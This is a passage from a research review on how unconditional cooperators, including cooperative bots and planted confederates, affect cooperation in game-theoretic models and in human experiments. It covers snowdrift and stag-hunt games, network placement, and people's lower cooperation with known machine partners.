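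When Zhang gave the stubborn players themselves a chance of just over 1% of updating each time their turn came, cooperation among the other players returned to nearly the level it would have reached without them. Stubborn cooperators outside the clusters eventually became defectors, so the defectors around them had nobody left to exploit. This helps by removing unconditional cooperators where they do harm, so it hardly makes them useful.

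Si and colleagues' mixed-strategy model appears to be an exception to the fall in cooperation under strong selection. Each player has a probability of cooperating, draws an action from it, and earns the payoff from that action. Imitators copy the probability, not the action. Bots that cooperated with probability 0.9 raised cooperation at every dilemma strength tested, and the effect grew as their share increased.

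This happens because the bots sometimes defect. Suppose a bot defects while three of its neighbours cooperate. It earns 3T, more than a permanent defector with only two cooperating neighbours. A player who sees this copies the bot's strategy and from then on cooperates 90% of the time. When Si and colleagues used expected payoffs instead, the bots no longer had these occasional high payoffs, and they suppressed cooperation again. A bot that always cooperated would never earn a defector's payoff either, so the result gives little support for adding unconditional cooperators.

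### The snowdrift game

Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. A clear road is worth 1.5 to each, and clearing it costs 1, which they split if both shovel. This gives

| | Partner shovels | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver shovels | 1 (R) | 0.5 (S) |
| Driver waits | 1.5 (T) | 0 (P) |

A driver does best to wait if the other will shovel, but to shovel if the other will wait. The payoff for cooperating with a defector (S) is larger than the payoff for mutual defection (P), so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the partner does.

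In a large well-mixed population, cooperating and defecting earn the same when the chance of meeting a cooperator is

k = (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)),

which is 50% here. If fewer people cooperate, cooperating pays more and spreads. If more do, defecting pays more. Players who follow payoffs therefore settle with total cooperation at k.

Adding unconditional cooperators does not change k, so ordinary players cut back until the total returns to it. Solving z + (1 − z)x = k gives

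x = (k − z)/(1 − z).

With k at 50%, replacing 20 of 100 players with unconditional cooperators keeps the total at 50 cooperators, so only 30 of the other 80 players cooperate. Their cooperation rate falls from 50% to 37.5%. It reaches zero at z = 50% and stays there, so adding more unconditional cooperators raises the total. Huang and colleagues call the stage up to z = 50% neutral substitution and the stage beyond it over-cooperation.

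Until z reaches k, adding unconditional cooperators makes ordinary players cooperate less, by just enough to keep total cooperation the same. Everyone, including the unconditional cooperators, still earns 0.75 per encounter. Adding unconditional defectors makes ordinary players cooperate more. If defectors make up 20% of the population, cooperation among the others rises from 50% to 62.5%.

### When copying outweighs substitution

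The formula for x assumes that players respond only to payoffs. Players who copy others can pick up cooperation from unconditional cooperators, which moves x in the opposite direction. Masuda studied this snowdrift game and found cooperation among ordinary players well above 50% under many conditions, especially when selection was weak. The next table gives the solutions of the equations for the two imitation rules in the previous section.

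| Cooperator share (z) | Payoffs only | Pairwise comparison, β = 10 | Pairwise comparison, β = 1 | Moran process, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 47% | 63% | 61% |
| 20% | 38% | 43% | 74% | 75% |
| 50% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

At β = 10, copying reduces the fall in cooperation but does not prevent it. Cardillo and Masuda found the same gradual decline in simulations of this game, both in a well-mixed population and on networks with and without hubs. At β = 1, cooperation rises instead. When unconditional cooperators make up 20% of the population, the two effects cancel at a β of about 4.

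At β = 10, cooperation among ordinary players falls as unconditional cooperators are added, until unconditional cooperators make up roughly 85% of the population and only about 14% of ordinary players cooperate. Beyond that point, cooperation among ordinary players rises again because they have so many cooperators to imitate.

In the Moran process, adding unconditional cooperators increases cooperation among ordinary players even under the strongest selection Masuda considered, w = 1. The equation then reduces to x = 0.5 + y, where x is the fraction of ordinary players who cooperate and y is the number of unconditional cooperators per ordinary player. Adding ten unconditional cooperators per 100 ordinary players therefore leads ten more of those 100 to cooperate, whereas under pure substitution some would have stopped. Under weaker selection, w = 0.1, adding five per 100 is enough for full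 cooperation.

### A lower barrier and a lower ceiling

Some games combine the snowdrift game's substitution with the stag hunt's critical mass. In *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, Dong, Guo and colleagues studied multiplayer stag hunts in a well-mixed population. A minority of unconditional cooperators made it easier for cooperation to start but lowered the level at which it settled. Unconditional cooperators can therefore lower cooperation even without a grid or a two-player snowdrift game.

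A simple game of this kind, though not the one they analysed, has groups of three. Each member gains 1 if at least two contribute, and each contributor gives up 0.32. A player's contribution makes a difference only when exactly one of the other two contributes, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the total cooperation rate. Contributing therefore raises a player's expected payoff when 2p(1 − p) is above 0.32, which is when p is between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, the group will probably fail whether or not the player contributes, and above 80% it will probably succeed either way. If players move towards the choice with the higher payoff, the cooperation rate settles at either zero or 80%.

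| Cooperator share (z) | Cooperation ordinary players must exceed to get started | Level at which they then settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 11% | 78% |
| 20% | 0% | 75% |
| 40% | none needed | 67% |

If a population starts with no cooperation, adding unconditional cooperators has no effect on ordinary players until the share of unconditional cooperators is just above 20%. Cooperation among ordinary players then jumps from zero to about 75%, and each additional unconditional cooperator lowers it. If the population is already at the high level, cooperation among ordinary players falls as soon as unconditional cooperators are added.

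In Dong and colleagues' model, the double effect also depends on population size. It largely persists in very large populations, but in smaller ones, unconditional cooperators either make little difference or consistently increase cooperation.

### Network shape and placement

Cluster disruption depends on players having a limited set of neighbours. In Wang and Sun's unstructured population, unconditional cooperators always promoted cooperation. Hubs can also reverse the effect, as in Cardillo and Masuda's prisoner's dilemma. Substitution does not require a particular network, and it appeared on every kind of network they simulated.

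All these simulations place the unconditional cooperators at random, which Zhang names as a limitation. Random placement is probably close to the worst arrangement on the grid in the first example. Nine unconditional cooperators isolated among defectors earn −0.8 each, so imitators have no reason to copy them. If the nine form a three-by-three block, the one in the middle of each side earns 4.7 and the defector facing it earns 3.3, so cooperation can start to spread outwards. The block also has an advantage over an ordinary cluster because its members never switch to defection.

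*A new sociology of humans and machines*, a 2024 review, reaches the usual conclusion that cooperative bots succeed when they are well dispersed in regular and random networks, or central in networks where a few members have most of the connections. Its reasoning is that people reciprocate and imitate cooperation, so dispersed bots influence more of them. That makes sense if people copy cooperative neighbours with little regard for earnings. But if they copy whoever earns most, dispersing the bots also lets more defectors benefit from them. The review itself mentions a case in which several well-dispersed bots failed to increase cooperation.

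Concentrating unconditional cooperators can also limit substitution for another reason. For example, two separate communities of 100 people each might play a snowdrift game in which players follow payoffs and 50 people in each community would cooperate if none did so unconditionally. If 70 of the 200 people are unconditional cooperators and they are split evenly, only 15 ordinary players cooperate in each community, and total cooperation stays at 100. If all 70 are in one community, its 30 ordinary players defect, but the other community still has its 50 cooperators, so the total is 120. Concentration helps only because 70 exceeds the 50 who would have cooperated in that community anyway. With only 40 unconditional cooperators, 60 ordinary players would cooperate under either arrangement.

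## How do people respond to partners who always cooperate?

In the models, the effect of unconditional cooperators depends on whether ordinary players copy them, exploit them or take them as a reason to cooperate. To see what people do, researchers add players, usually computer programs, that cooperate in every round, and don't tell the participants. The participants have to guess a partner's strategy from its past moves, and even a partner that has cooperated ten times in a row might retaliate against a defection.

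In most of the recent experiments, people cooperated somewhat more when one of their partners always cooperated. In two, it made little difference. Only one experiment varied the number of planted cooperators, and people contributed less with two than with one.

### Two-player games

*Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) summarizes experiments from the 1960s that paired people with programmed partners, and reports that people mostly exploited partners who always cooperated. Solomon's participants in 1960 found these partners puzzling and took advantage of them. Lave reported in 1965 that people cooperated with such a partner early on, but that those who realized it would never retaliate tended to switch to steady defection. In a 1967 experiment by Deutsch, Epstein and colleagues, people defected more against a partner who answered defection with cooperation than against one who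 cooperated conditionally.

A self-interested player should exploit a partner who never retaliates. Lave found that this takes time, because people have to defect and see what happens before they know it is safe.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind, with 4,171 US adults in two studies. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Some participants believed the program was another person. (The others knew it was a bot, and cooperated less.)

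People cooperated more with the unconditional cooperator than with the random partner. The odds of cooperating were 2.3 times as high in the first study and 2.6 times as high in the second. Someone who would cooperate half the time with a random partner would cooperate about 70% of the time with an unconditional cooperator. With a tit-for-tat partner, they would cooperate 72% of the time in the first study and 80% in the second.

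These results conflict with the early ones less than they seem to. An unconditional cooperator did better than a random partner, but no better than a reciprocator, and perhaps worse. Harrell and Traeger also found that people took about as long to first defect against an unconditional cooperator as against a reciprocator. This is little evidence about exploitation, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look identical until the participant defects. Ten rounds may also be too few for many people to discover that their partner never retaliates.

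Participants then played ten rounds with a real person. Those who had just played an unconditional cooperator cooperated more than those who had played a random partner. In the first study, however, both members of each new pair had faced the same kind of program, so they could reinforce each other's habits. When Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of which program they had faced, the advantage faded by about the third round. The advantage from tit-for-tat lasted until about the fifth. The unconditional cooperators' influence was therefore brief, unlike in the threshold model of a single encounter, where a population can keep cooperating after they leave.

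### People who happen to contribute every time

Weber and Murnighan argue that unconditional cooperators have more influence in groups than in pairs. Someone who contributes every time can make cooperation look like the group's norm, which may persuade members who are unsure what to do. Reciprocity is also harder to use in a group, because withholding a contribution punishes everyone, including those who contributed.

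One study first reanalyzed public goods games from a data set by Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman, in which groups of four played six rounds. In each round, each person could keep 60 cents or give it up so that every member, including the giver, received 40 cents. In 9 of the 35 groups, at least one person contributed in every round. The others in those groups contributed in 49% of the last four rounds, compared with 34% in groups without a consistent contributor.

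In a second data set, from Isaac, Walker and Williams, 108 students could contribute any part of their money in each of ten rounds. Here, a consistent contributor was anyone who gave something every round. In groups with a consistent contributor, the other members gave 30% of their money in the last six rounds, compared with 13% in groups without one.

Neither comparison shows that consistent contributors caused the difference, since people may contribute every time only because the others in their group do. For example, four people who would each stop at the first defection could all contribute from start to finish and count as consistent contributors. Circumstances clearly affected who contributed consistently. In the second data set, 33% of participants did so when each token contributed returned 0.75 tokens to every member, but only 9% did when it returned 0.30.

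Conditional cooperators can easily be mistaken for unconditional ones. In the month-long experiment reported in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 15% to 20% of the ten-round games had no defections, so someone who saw only those games would think both players always cooperated. But the roughly 40% of participants whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators stopped cooperating as soon as a partner defected, and started again only with the next partner.

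The resilient cooperators cooperated only conditionally, and this affected how the self-interested participants played. Early in the month, the self-interested participants defected in earlier and earlier rounds, but this stopped after about a week. Mao and colleagues simulated self-interested learners in populations with different shares of resilient cooperators. Below a share of about 10%, the learners eventually defected from the first round. Above it, they cooperated for part of each game, and at 40% they cooperated until about round eight, as the self-interested participants had.

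The earlier formula for the critical share of reciprocators gives 11% with these payoffs (T = 7, R = 5, P = 3, S = 1), close to the simulated threshold. That threshold comes only from the simulation, because the experiment observed a single population. If the same 40% cooperated unconditionally, nobody would retaliate, and the learners would learn to defect from the first round.

### One planted contributor in a group of four

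To test cause and effect, Weber and Murnighan ran two experiments in which some groups included a confederate, a person working with the researchers, who contributed in every round. Groups of four played 20 rounds with the same payoffs as in the first data set, in units instead of cents, and everyone could see what each numbered member had done. Weber and Murnighan report large effects over the last 16 rounds, but they left some of the most cooperative control groups out of the comparison. In the first experiment, they dropped a control group in which one person had contributed for 18 rounds. In the second, they excluded five of the nine control groups because someone had contributed every time. They did not screen the groups with a confederate in this way.

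A participant who contributes every time is still an ordinary player, so groups with such a participant belong in the comparison. The last column of the table includes them again, using the paper's averages.

| Rounds in which participants contributed | With a confederate | Control groups used in the comparison | All control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 59% | 43% | 52% |
| Second experiment | 70% | 25% | 56% |

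The effect of the confederate shrinks from 16 to 7 percentage points in the first experiment and from 45 to 14 in the second. With only 14 groups in one experiment and 20 in the other, chance could easily produce differences of this size, so the data are consistent with a modest rise in cooperation but do not establish one.

Unlike Lave's participants, these participants showed no sign of learning to exploit the confederate. In the first experiment, everyone in these groups noticed that someone always contributed. They still contributed in 65% of the last five rounds, slightly more than their average, whereas people in public goods games usually contribute less towards the end.

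Participants also responded differently depending on who the contributor seemed to be. In the second experiment, Weber and Murnighan described the confederate to some groups as a PhD student and to others as a part-time secretary. Participants contributed in 77% of rounds with the apparent PhD student and 61% with the apparent secretary. No participant ranked the secretary as the most influential member.

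In the second experiment, participants who played with a confederate also reported a stronger sense that contributing was the right thing to do. This difference was not statistically significant in the first experiment. Participants answered these questions after playing, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

### One or two planted contributors in a network

In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) varied how many of a participant's neighbours were unconditional cooperators. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and arranged 24 players in a network where each had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and could contribute any number of them. Each point contributed gave 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour.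 Players could see what each neighbour had contributed but not what the neighbour had earned.

Suri and Watts first ran 23 games with people in all 24 positions, using five networks that ranged from four separate groups of six to a random network. Average contributions were about the same in all five. In 13 further games, they filled four positions with programs that always contributed all 10 points, placed so that nearly every participant had exactly one as a neighbour. The other 20 players contributed more in every type of network. In another 17 games, the programs contributed nothing, and the other players contributed less.

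Suri and Watts show the averages only in graphs, but they also compared the extra points given by the four programs, which always contributed the full amount, with the extra points given by the 20 participants. In four of the five networks, the participants' extra points added up to more than the programs'. The average participant's increase was therefore more than a fifth of each program's. If people would otherwise have given 5 points, each program gave 5 extra, and each participant gave more than 1 extra on average.

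In a final series of 20 games, Suri and Watts kept four programs but placed them in two adjacent pairs. Some participants had two unconditional cooperators among their five neighbours, while others had none and were connected to one only through another participant. People with two such neighbours contributed more than people in games without programs, but less than people with one in the earlier series. Suri and Watts conclude that too many unconditional cooperators encourage free riding.

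This is the most direct evidence for a range in which adding more unconditional cooperators makes other people cooperate less. The range would lie somewhere between one and two unconditional cooperators among five neighbours (20% to 40%), and contributions within it would still be higher than with none.

One difficulty with the free-riding explanation is that the gain from free riding is no greater with two unconditional cooperators than with one. Keeping a point always gains a player 0.6 points, whatever the neighbours do. This differs from the snowdrift game, where cooperating pays less once others cooperate.

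One possible reason for the drop is that people contribute partly to encourage others, and adding a second program reduces the number of neighbours who can respond from four to three out of five. But adding the first program also removes a neighbour who could respond, and contributions rose when it was added. The explanation therefore works only if the first program's example outweighs that loss and the second program's example is weaker.

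Participants' human neighbours also differed between the two arrangements. When Suri and Watts spread the programs out, almost all of a participant's human neighbours had a program beside them too, and so were contributing more than usual. When they put the programs in pairs, some of those neighbours had none. If people give 5 points with a program next to them and 4 without, a participant with one program sees neighbours contribute 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 points, while a participant with two sees between 32 and 35. The second program contributes 10 points but adds only 2 to 5 to the total a participant sees. This could hide much of a rise in participants' contributions, but it would not by itself produce a fall.

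The comparison also combines games from different weeks. To check whether contributions had generally declined over time, Suri and Watts ran more games without programs and found that contributions had, if anything, risen slightly. They show confidence intervals for the averages but report no test of the difference between one and two programs. They also did not randomly assign participants to one or two programs within the same series, so the drop is not strong evidence until it is replicated.

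### Does the influence spread?

Participants two steps away from the paired programs contributed slightly less than people in the same positions did in games without programs. Suri and Watts conclude that cooperation spread only to direct neighbours. But judging from their results, any further spread would have been hard to see. If 5 extra points from a program lead a neighbour to contribute about 1 more, that extra point should add at most about 0.2 to the next person's contribution, which is far too little to produce the kind of cascade Granovetter described.

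*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the review *A new sociology of humans and machines*, describes an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel with a similar result. People knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. The artificial players' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but cooperation did not rise significantly in the network as a whole.

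If influence stops at direct neighbours, the best arrangement is to spread unconditional cooperators out, as Suri and Watts recommend. In the models of players on a grid, clustering them worked better, because scattered cooperators enriched defectors, whom others then copied. What people can see about their neighbours may explain part of this difference. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes three earlier experiments on fixed networks in which people saw their neighbours' earnings as well as their choices. In those experiments, defectors with many cooperating neighbours were no more likely than other defectors to start cooperating.

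Jordan and colleagues analysed a fixed network where people did not see their neighbours' earnings. A defector's odds of switching to cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when all the neighbours had cooperated as when none had. Seeing that defectors earn more may discourage people from following cooperators, much as stronger selection does in the models. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and the cooperating neighbours were ordinary players, some of whom may have been responding to the participant's earlier choices.

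### Two experiments with little effect

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, connected each of 16 people to a bot that always cooperated. Participants had about 4.4 human neighbours at first, so the bot made up about 18% of a person's connections. (The paper's 11.8% is a share of all possible connections.) In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. After each round, a few pairs of people could form or break a connection.

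In eight groups without bots, cooperation fell from 65% in the first round to 36% in the last. Adding bots that always cooperated or bots that played tit-for-tat did not materially change this decline. With only eight groups in each condition, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Other bots in the experiment also always cooperated, but offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a connection with another person. When the bots offered to cut ties with defectors, cooperation rose from 60% to 79%. When they offered new ties to cooperators, cooperation fell from 70% to 32%, because defectors could attach themselves to people who cooperated. Random offers kept cooperation steady at about 68%. All three cases had the same number of unconditional cooperators, so the difference came from who could play with whom.

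In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each person received 100 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.375 to each of the four players. The bot either gave all 100 tokens, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell that one member always contributed. The bot's strategy had little effect on how much the others gave or whether they cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma afterward.

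In the same data, people contributed more after rounds in which their group had contributed more, which looks like conditional cooperation. But a fully contributing bot put in 100 tokens more per round than a free-riding one, with little effect on what the others contributed. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect lasting differences between groups rather than responses to others' contributions. The evidence for no effect is limited, however, because the 236 participants formed only about 80 groups, or roughly 26 for each bot strategy, and people in the same group influence one another.

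The experiments with planted cooperators in groups differ greatly in how much the other players gain from a contribution relative to what it costs the contributor. The third column of the table gives this ratio.

| Experiment | Unconditional cooperators among a participant's partners | Others' gain per unit of cost | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Murnighan | 1 of 3 | 6 | Rise of 7 and 14 points, using all control groups |
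| Suri and Watts | 1 of 5 | 3.3 | Rise |
| Suri and Watts | 2 of 5 | 3.3 | Smaller rise |
| Shirado and Christakis | 1 of about 5 | 2 | Little or none |
| *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* | 1 of 3 | 1.8 | Little or none |

Unconditional cooperators seem to have had more influence where contributions were more productive. This would fit the one-shot experiments in which people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. Similarly, in Weber and Murnighan's second data set, the presence of a consistent contributor was associated with larger contributions from others when the gain per unit of cost was 9, but not when it was 1.3. However, very few experiments support this pattern, and they also differ in length, whether people could change partners and how much participants could see.

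### Do people exploit cooperators once there are many?

Tsvetkova and colleagues write that people wait for someone else to cooperate before they do, but become more likely to exploit others once they see many cooperators. They suggest this is why a few hidden cooperative bots work best when spread out. They cite an experiment by Suri and Watts.

Most people cooperate without waiting to see whether others will. In the groups without bots that Shirado and Christakis studied, 65% cooperated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's choice. On the first day of the experiment by Mao and colleagues, more than 80% did. Many people then stop when others don't cooperate, so an unconditional cooperator may do more to sustain cooperation than to start it.

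The second half is based on comparing one program with two, and two neighbours out of five is not really "many". No other experiment here tested the same thing, but three used other ways to vary how much cooperation people met. The next table shows their results beside Suri and Watts's.

| Experiment | What varied | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | Neighbours who always contribute: 0, 1 or 2 of 5 | Lowest with 0, highest with 1, in between with 2 |
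| Harrell and Traeger | A single partner who never cooperates, chooses at random or always cooperates | Rises at each step |
| *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* | Tit-for-tat partners: 20%, 50% or 80% of 20 partners | 48.5% with these partners at the lowest share, 58% at the highest |
| Jordan and colleagues | Ordinary neighbours who cooperated in the last round, from none to all | Defectors switch to cooperation more often as the share rises |

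None of the other three studies shows a fall in cooperation, but none tests the question directly. Harrell and Traeger changed how often one partner cooperated, not how many partners always did. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, the cooperative partners were reciprocators, and people lose by exploiting a reciprocator. The main analysis by Jordan and colleagues assumes a steady trend, so it could miss a rise followed by a fall.

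In public goods groups, the evidence that adding unconditional cooperators reduces cooperation over some range is weak. It comes from one unrepeated comparison between separate series of games, and the payoffs give no obvious reason for the drop. There is better evidence that a first unconditional cooperator can raise contributions, because Suri and Watts saw this in all five kinds of network, but other experiments found anything from a modest rise to almost none.

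In the early two-player experiments, people exploited partners who never retaliated. These experiments compared such partners with reciprocators, so they suggest that replacing reciprocators with unconditional cooperators would lower cooperation. They do not show what happens when unconditional cooperators replace a mixed group of ordinary people, many of whom would have defected.

Most of the response curve remains unmeasured. In the experiments, planted cooperators made up either 40% or less of a participant's partners or, in the two-player games, all of them. These experiments could not have detected a steep fall above 40%, or a sudden jump like the one in the earlier illustration with two kinds of player. Researchers could detect either one with Suri and Watts's design by randomly assigning each participant between zero and five neighbours who always contribute.

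## Does it matter whether players know about the cooperators?

Most people in the experiments so far did not know that some of their partners would cooperate whatever happened. A player could know that unconditional cooperators exist, how common they are, or which partners they are. Knowing that a partner is a bot is different, because a bot can follow any strategy and might retaliate.

### If players can recognize the cooperators

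In a repeated game, a self-interested player who can identify the unconditional cooperators defects against them and treats everyone else as if the cooperators were not there. This removes the ceiling on the share of cooperators, because exploiting one no longer risks losing a reciprocator's cooperation. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.8, ordinary players can cooperate fully with one another even if 70% of their partners are unconditional cooperators.

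In a single encounter, players lose a benefit if they can recognize unconditional cooperators. Hidden cooperators raise the chance that a stranger will cooperate, possibly above the threshold at which conditional cooperators will cooperate too. If every unconditional cooperator wears a badge, a stranger without one must be an ordinary player, and adding more badge-wearers doesn't make that stranger more likely to cooperate.

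The table compares hidden and recognizable cooperators in three games from earlier sections. In the repeated game, ordinary players use grim trigger unless they recognize an unconditional cooperator. The one-shot game is the high-greed game, where half the ordinary players are self-interested and half are conditional cooperators, who expect little cooperation at the start. In the snowdrift game, players respond only to payoffs.

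| Game | Cooperator share (z) | Ordinary players' cooperation, hidden | Ordinary players' cooperation, recognizable | With one another, recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated donation game | 40% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Repeated donation game | 70% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| One-shot, high greed | 40% | 9% | 30% | 12% |
| One-shot, high greed | 46% | 57% | 32% | 12% |
| Snowdrift | 40% | 17% | 30% | 50% |

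The last column does not depend on z. Ordinary players treat one another exactly as they would if there were no unconditional cooperators, so both the critical mass in the one-shot game and the substitution in the snowdrift game disappear when ordinary players meet each other.

In the one-shot game, letting players recognize the unconditional cooperators raises overall cooperation from 9% to 30% when z is 40%. Conditional cooperators want to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate, and they can now tell who will. This result assumes they value mutual cooperation with a programmed partner as much as with a person, which the experiments below give reason to doubt.

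### If players know only how common they are

Players who know the share of unconditional cooperators but cannot recognize them use it to work out their expected payoff. In a single encounter, only the total chance that a partner will cooperate matters, so experienced players learn little of use from an announcement of the share. New players learn more. A conditional cooperator with a threshold of 50% who hears that 55% of partners always cooperate will cooperate in the first encounter, even if they expect everyone else to defect. Without the announcement, the same person might start by defecting and take many encounters to learn that cooperation is common.

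Even a false announcement could lead to high cooperation. The mixed population in the table can sustain high cooperation without any unconditional cooperators if its conditional cooperators expect others to cooperate from the start, and the announcement could create that expectation.

In a repeated game, announcing a high share of unconditional cooperators can harm cooperation, because self-interested players learn that a trial defection is likely to leave them better off. If all the other partners play tit-for-tat, the break-even share is 25% by the earlier calculation.

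Players who know only that unconditional cooperators exist have to guess their share of the population. For a decision about one partner, only the average guess matters, because the expected payoff rises linearly with the share. A player who thinks that shares of 10% and 50% are equally likely acts as if the share were 30% and tests the partner. On average, the test loses 0.84 if the true share is 10% and gains 1.4 if it is 50%.

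### If players have to find out for themselves

Players who know nothing about a particular partner can learn from the partner's moves. Suppose 10% of partners cooperate unconditionally, 60% are reciprocators and 30% always defect. A partner opens with cooperation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this partner is an unconditional cooperator is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 14%.

A partner who cooperates on the opening move is not a defector, but could be either an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocator. After ten more rounds of mutual cooperation, the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator is still 14%, because a reciprocator would have made the same moves.

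A player can tell an unconditional cooperator from a reciprocator only by defecting. If reciprocators always retaliate, one defection is enough. If they forgive 20% of defections, a partner who cooperates after one defection is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.12), or 45%. The probability rises to 81% if the partner cooperates after each of two defections in a row, and to 95% after three.

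With these numbers, a self-interested player would not run the test, since 14% is below the break-even of 25%, so the unconditional cooperators stay hidden. The test becomes worth running once there is more than one unconditional cooperator for every three reciprocators, which here means a share above 20%. The number of defectors doesn't matter, because players can identify them in the first round.

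Real people defect out of curiosity, temptation or error, even when a calculating player would keep cooperating, and so they discover which partners cooperate unconditionally, as in Lave's early experiment.

### Announcing the odds

Andreoni and Miller told participants their chance of meeting a tit-for-tat computer, which is the closest thing to an announced cooperator share. The stated chance was also the true one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing about the computers from the effect of playing them. In the 50% condition, the average round of the first defection rose from below two to above five. This was probably learning rather than a response to the announcement, because Embrey and colleagues report the same rise among participants who had no computer opponents.

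Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *Conjecture, Uncertainty, and Cooperation in Prisoners-Dilemma Games*, tested the same theory in the same year. They separately varied whether players thought the other might be using tit-for-tat and how sure players were that the other preferred to defect. Either kind of uncertainty increased cooperation only in relatively restricted situations, and players cooperated much more than the theory predicted throughout. Kahn and Murnighan's own summary is much more cautious than the account by Embrey and colleagues, who treat the two experiments as agreeing. So the evidence that knowing the odds matters is mixed even for reciprocators, where the theory gives that knowledge a large role.

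### Announcing the strategy

Duffy and colleagues told players even more about their grim-trigger robot. Before each choice, the screen showed the robot's next move. With their payoffs (T = 120, R = 75, P = 30, S = 15), a player earns most by always cooperating if the continuation probability is above 50% and by always defecting if it is below.

Only two of 100 students and one of 149 online workers made the best choice every time in the 24 games they each played. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the robot was then certain to defect for the rest of the game.

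People did respond strongly to the incentives, though. As the continuation probability rose from 10% to 70%, first-round cooperation among students rose from 10% to 76%. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that cooperation among inexperienced people playing one another would rise only from about 46% to 56%. Knowing the strategy probably explains some of this difference, but the students were also playing a machine, which may have contributed.

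The games with a 10% continuation probability come close to a single encounter with a recognized cooperator. Participants knew that the robot would cooperate in the first round. Defecting gained them 45 points at once and risked only about 5 points of expected later earnings. Even so, 10% of the students and 26% of the online workers cooperated. Many players would presumably exploit a fully disclosed unconditional cooperator, but some would not.

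### Knowing that the partner is a machine

In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), nearly 2,000 people took part in nine experiments with one-shot games. Each person knew whether their partner was a human or an AI agent. The agents reproduced choices that people had made in the same games, so they were as cooperative as humans but did not cooperate unconditionally. The table shows how often participants cooperated in the first four experiments and the last one.

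| Game | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, moving first | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, moving second after the partner cooperated | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (another name for the snowdrift game) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, last move after a kind act | 43% | 22% |

Karpus and colleagues found that people expected machines to cooperate about as often as humans, so an expectation that machines are selfish does not explain why people cooperated less with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% expected a human partner to cooperate and 52% expected an AI to, a difference small enough to be chance. Predictions were also about equal in the other games. People cooperated less with machines only where they could profit from defecting against a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator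 halves a player's own earnings, the difference in cooperation was not significant, so a wish to beat the machine does not explain the results either.

In the trust game, the second player moves after the first has cooperated and cannot be punished, so the first player is in effect a known cooperator. Participants who moved second could take 100 points, or take 70 and give their partner 70. Three quarters chose the 70-70 split when the partner was human, and one third did when it was an AI.

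Under the earlier threshold formula, someone sure that their partner will cooperate should cooperate only if they value mutual cooperation at more than greed, which is 30 points, or 60 cents, in this prisoner's dilemma. Among participants who predicted cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. Fewer people seem to put that much value on mutual cooperation with a machine. If so, cooperators known to be machines would need to be more common than human ones to get the same people to cooperate.

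Participants who exploited a kind partner in the reciprocity game also reported less guilt when the partner was an AI. In most of these experiments, however, no identifiable person lost out when the AI was exploited. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the agent earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the trust game, but the effect weakened in the chicken game. Nobody has yet established whether the gap would remain if an identifiable person bore the machine's losses.

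### The label or the behaviour?

People might cooperate less with machines in repeated games because they know the opponent is a machine, or because machines play differently. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,847 people designed to separate these two explanations. Some played other people, some played an algorithm that copied the recorded choices of the first group, and others played an algorithm that had learned to maximize its own payoff. Everyone knew which kind of opponent they had. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game, leaving out each person's first three games.

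| Continuation probability | Human | Algorithm that imitates people | Algorithm that maximizes its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

Comparing the first two columns shows the effect of the label alone, because the imitator behaves as people do. Knowing that the partner was a machine reduced cooperation by 11 to 23 percentage points. The difference between the imitator and the maximizer is harder to interpret, because both the description and the behaviour changed. The maximizer never opened with cooperation at the two lower continuation probabilities, so people had good reason to stop cooperating with it.

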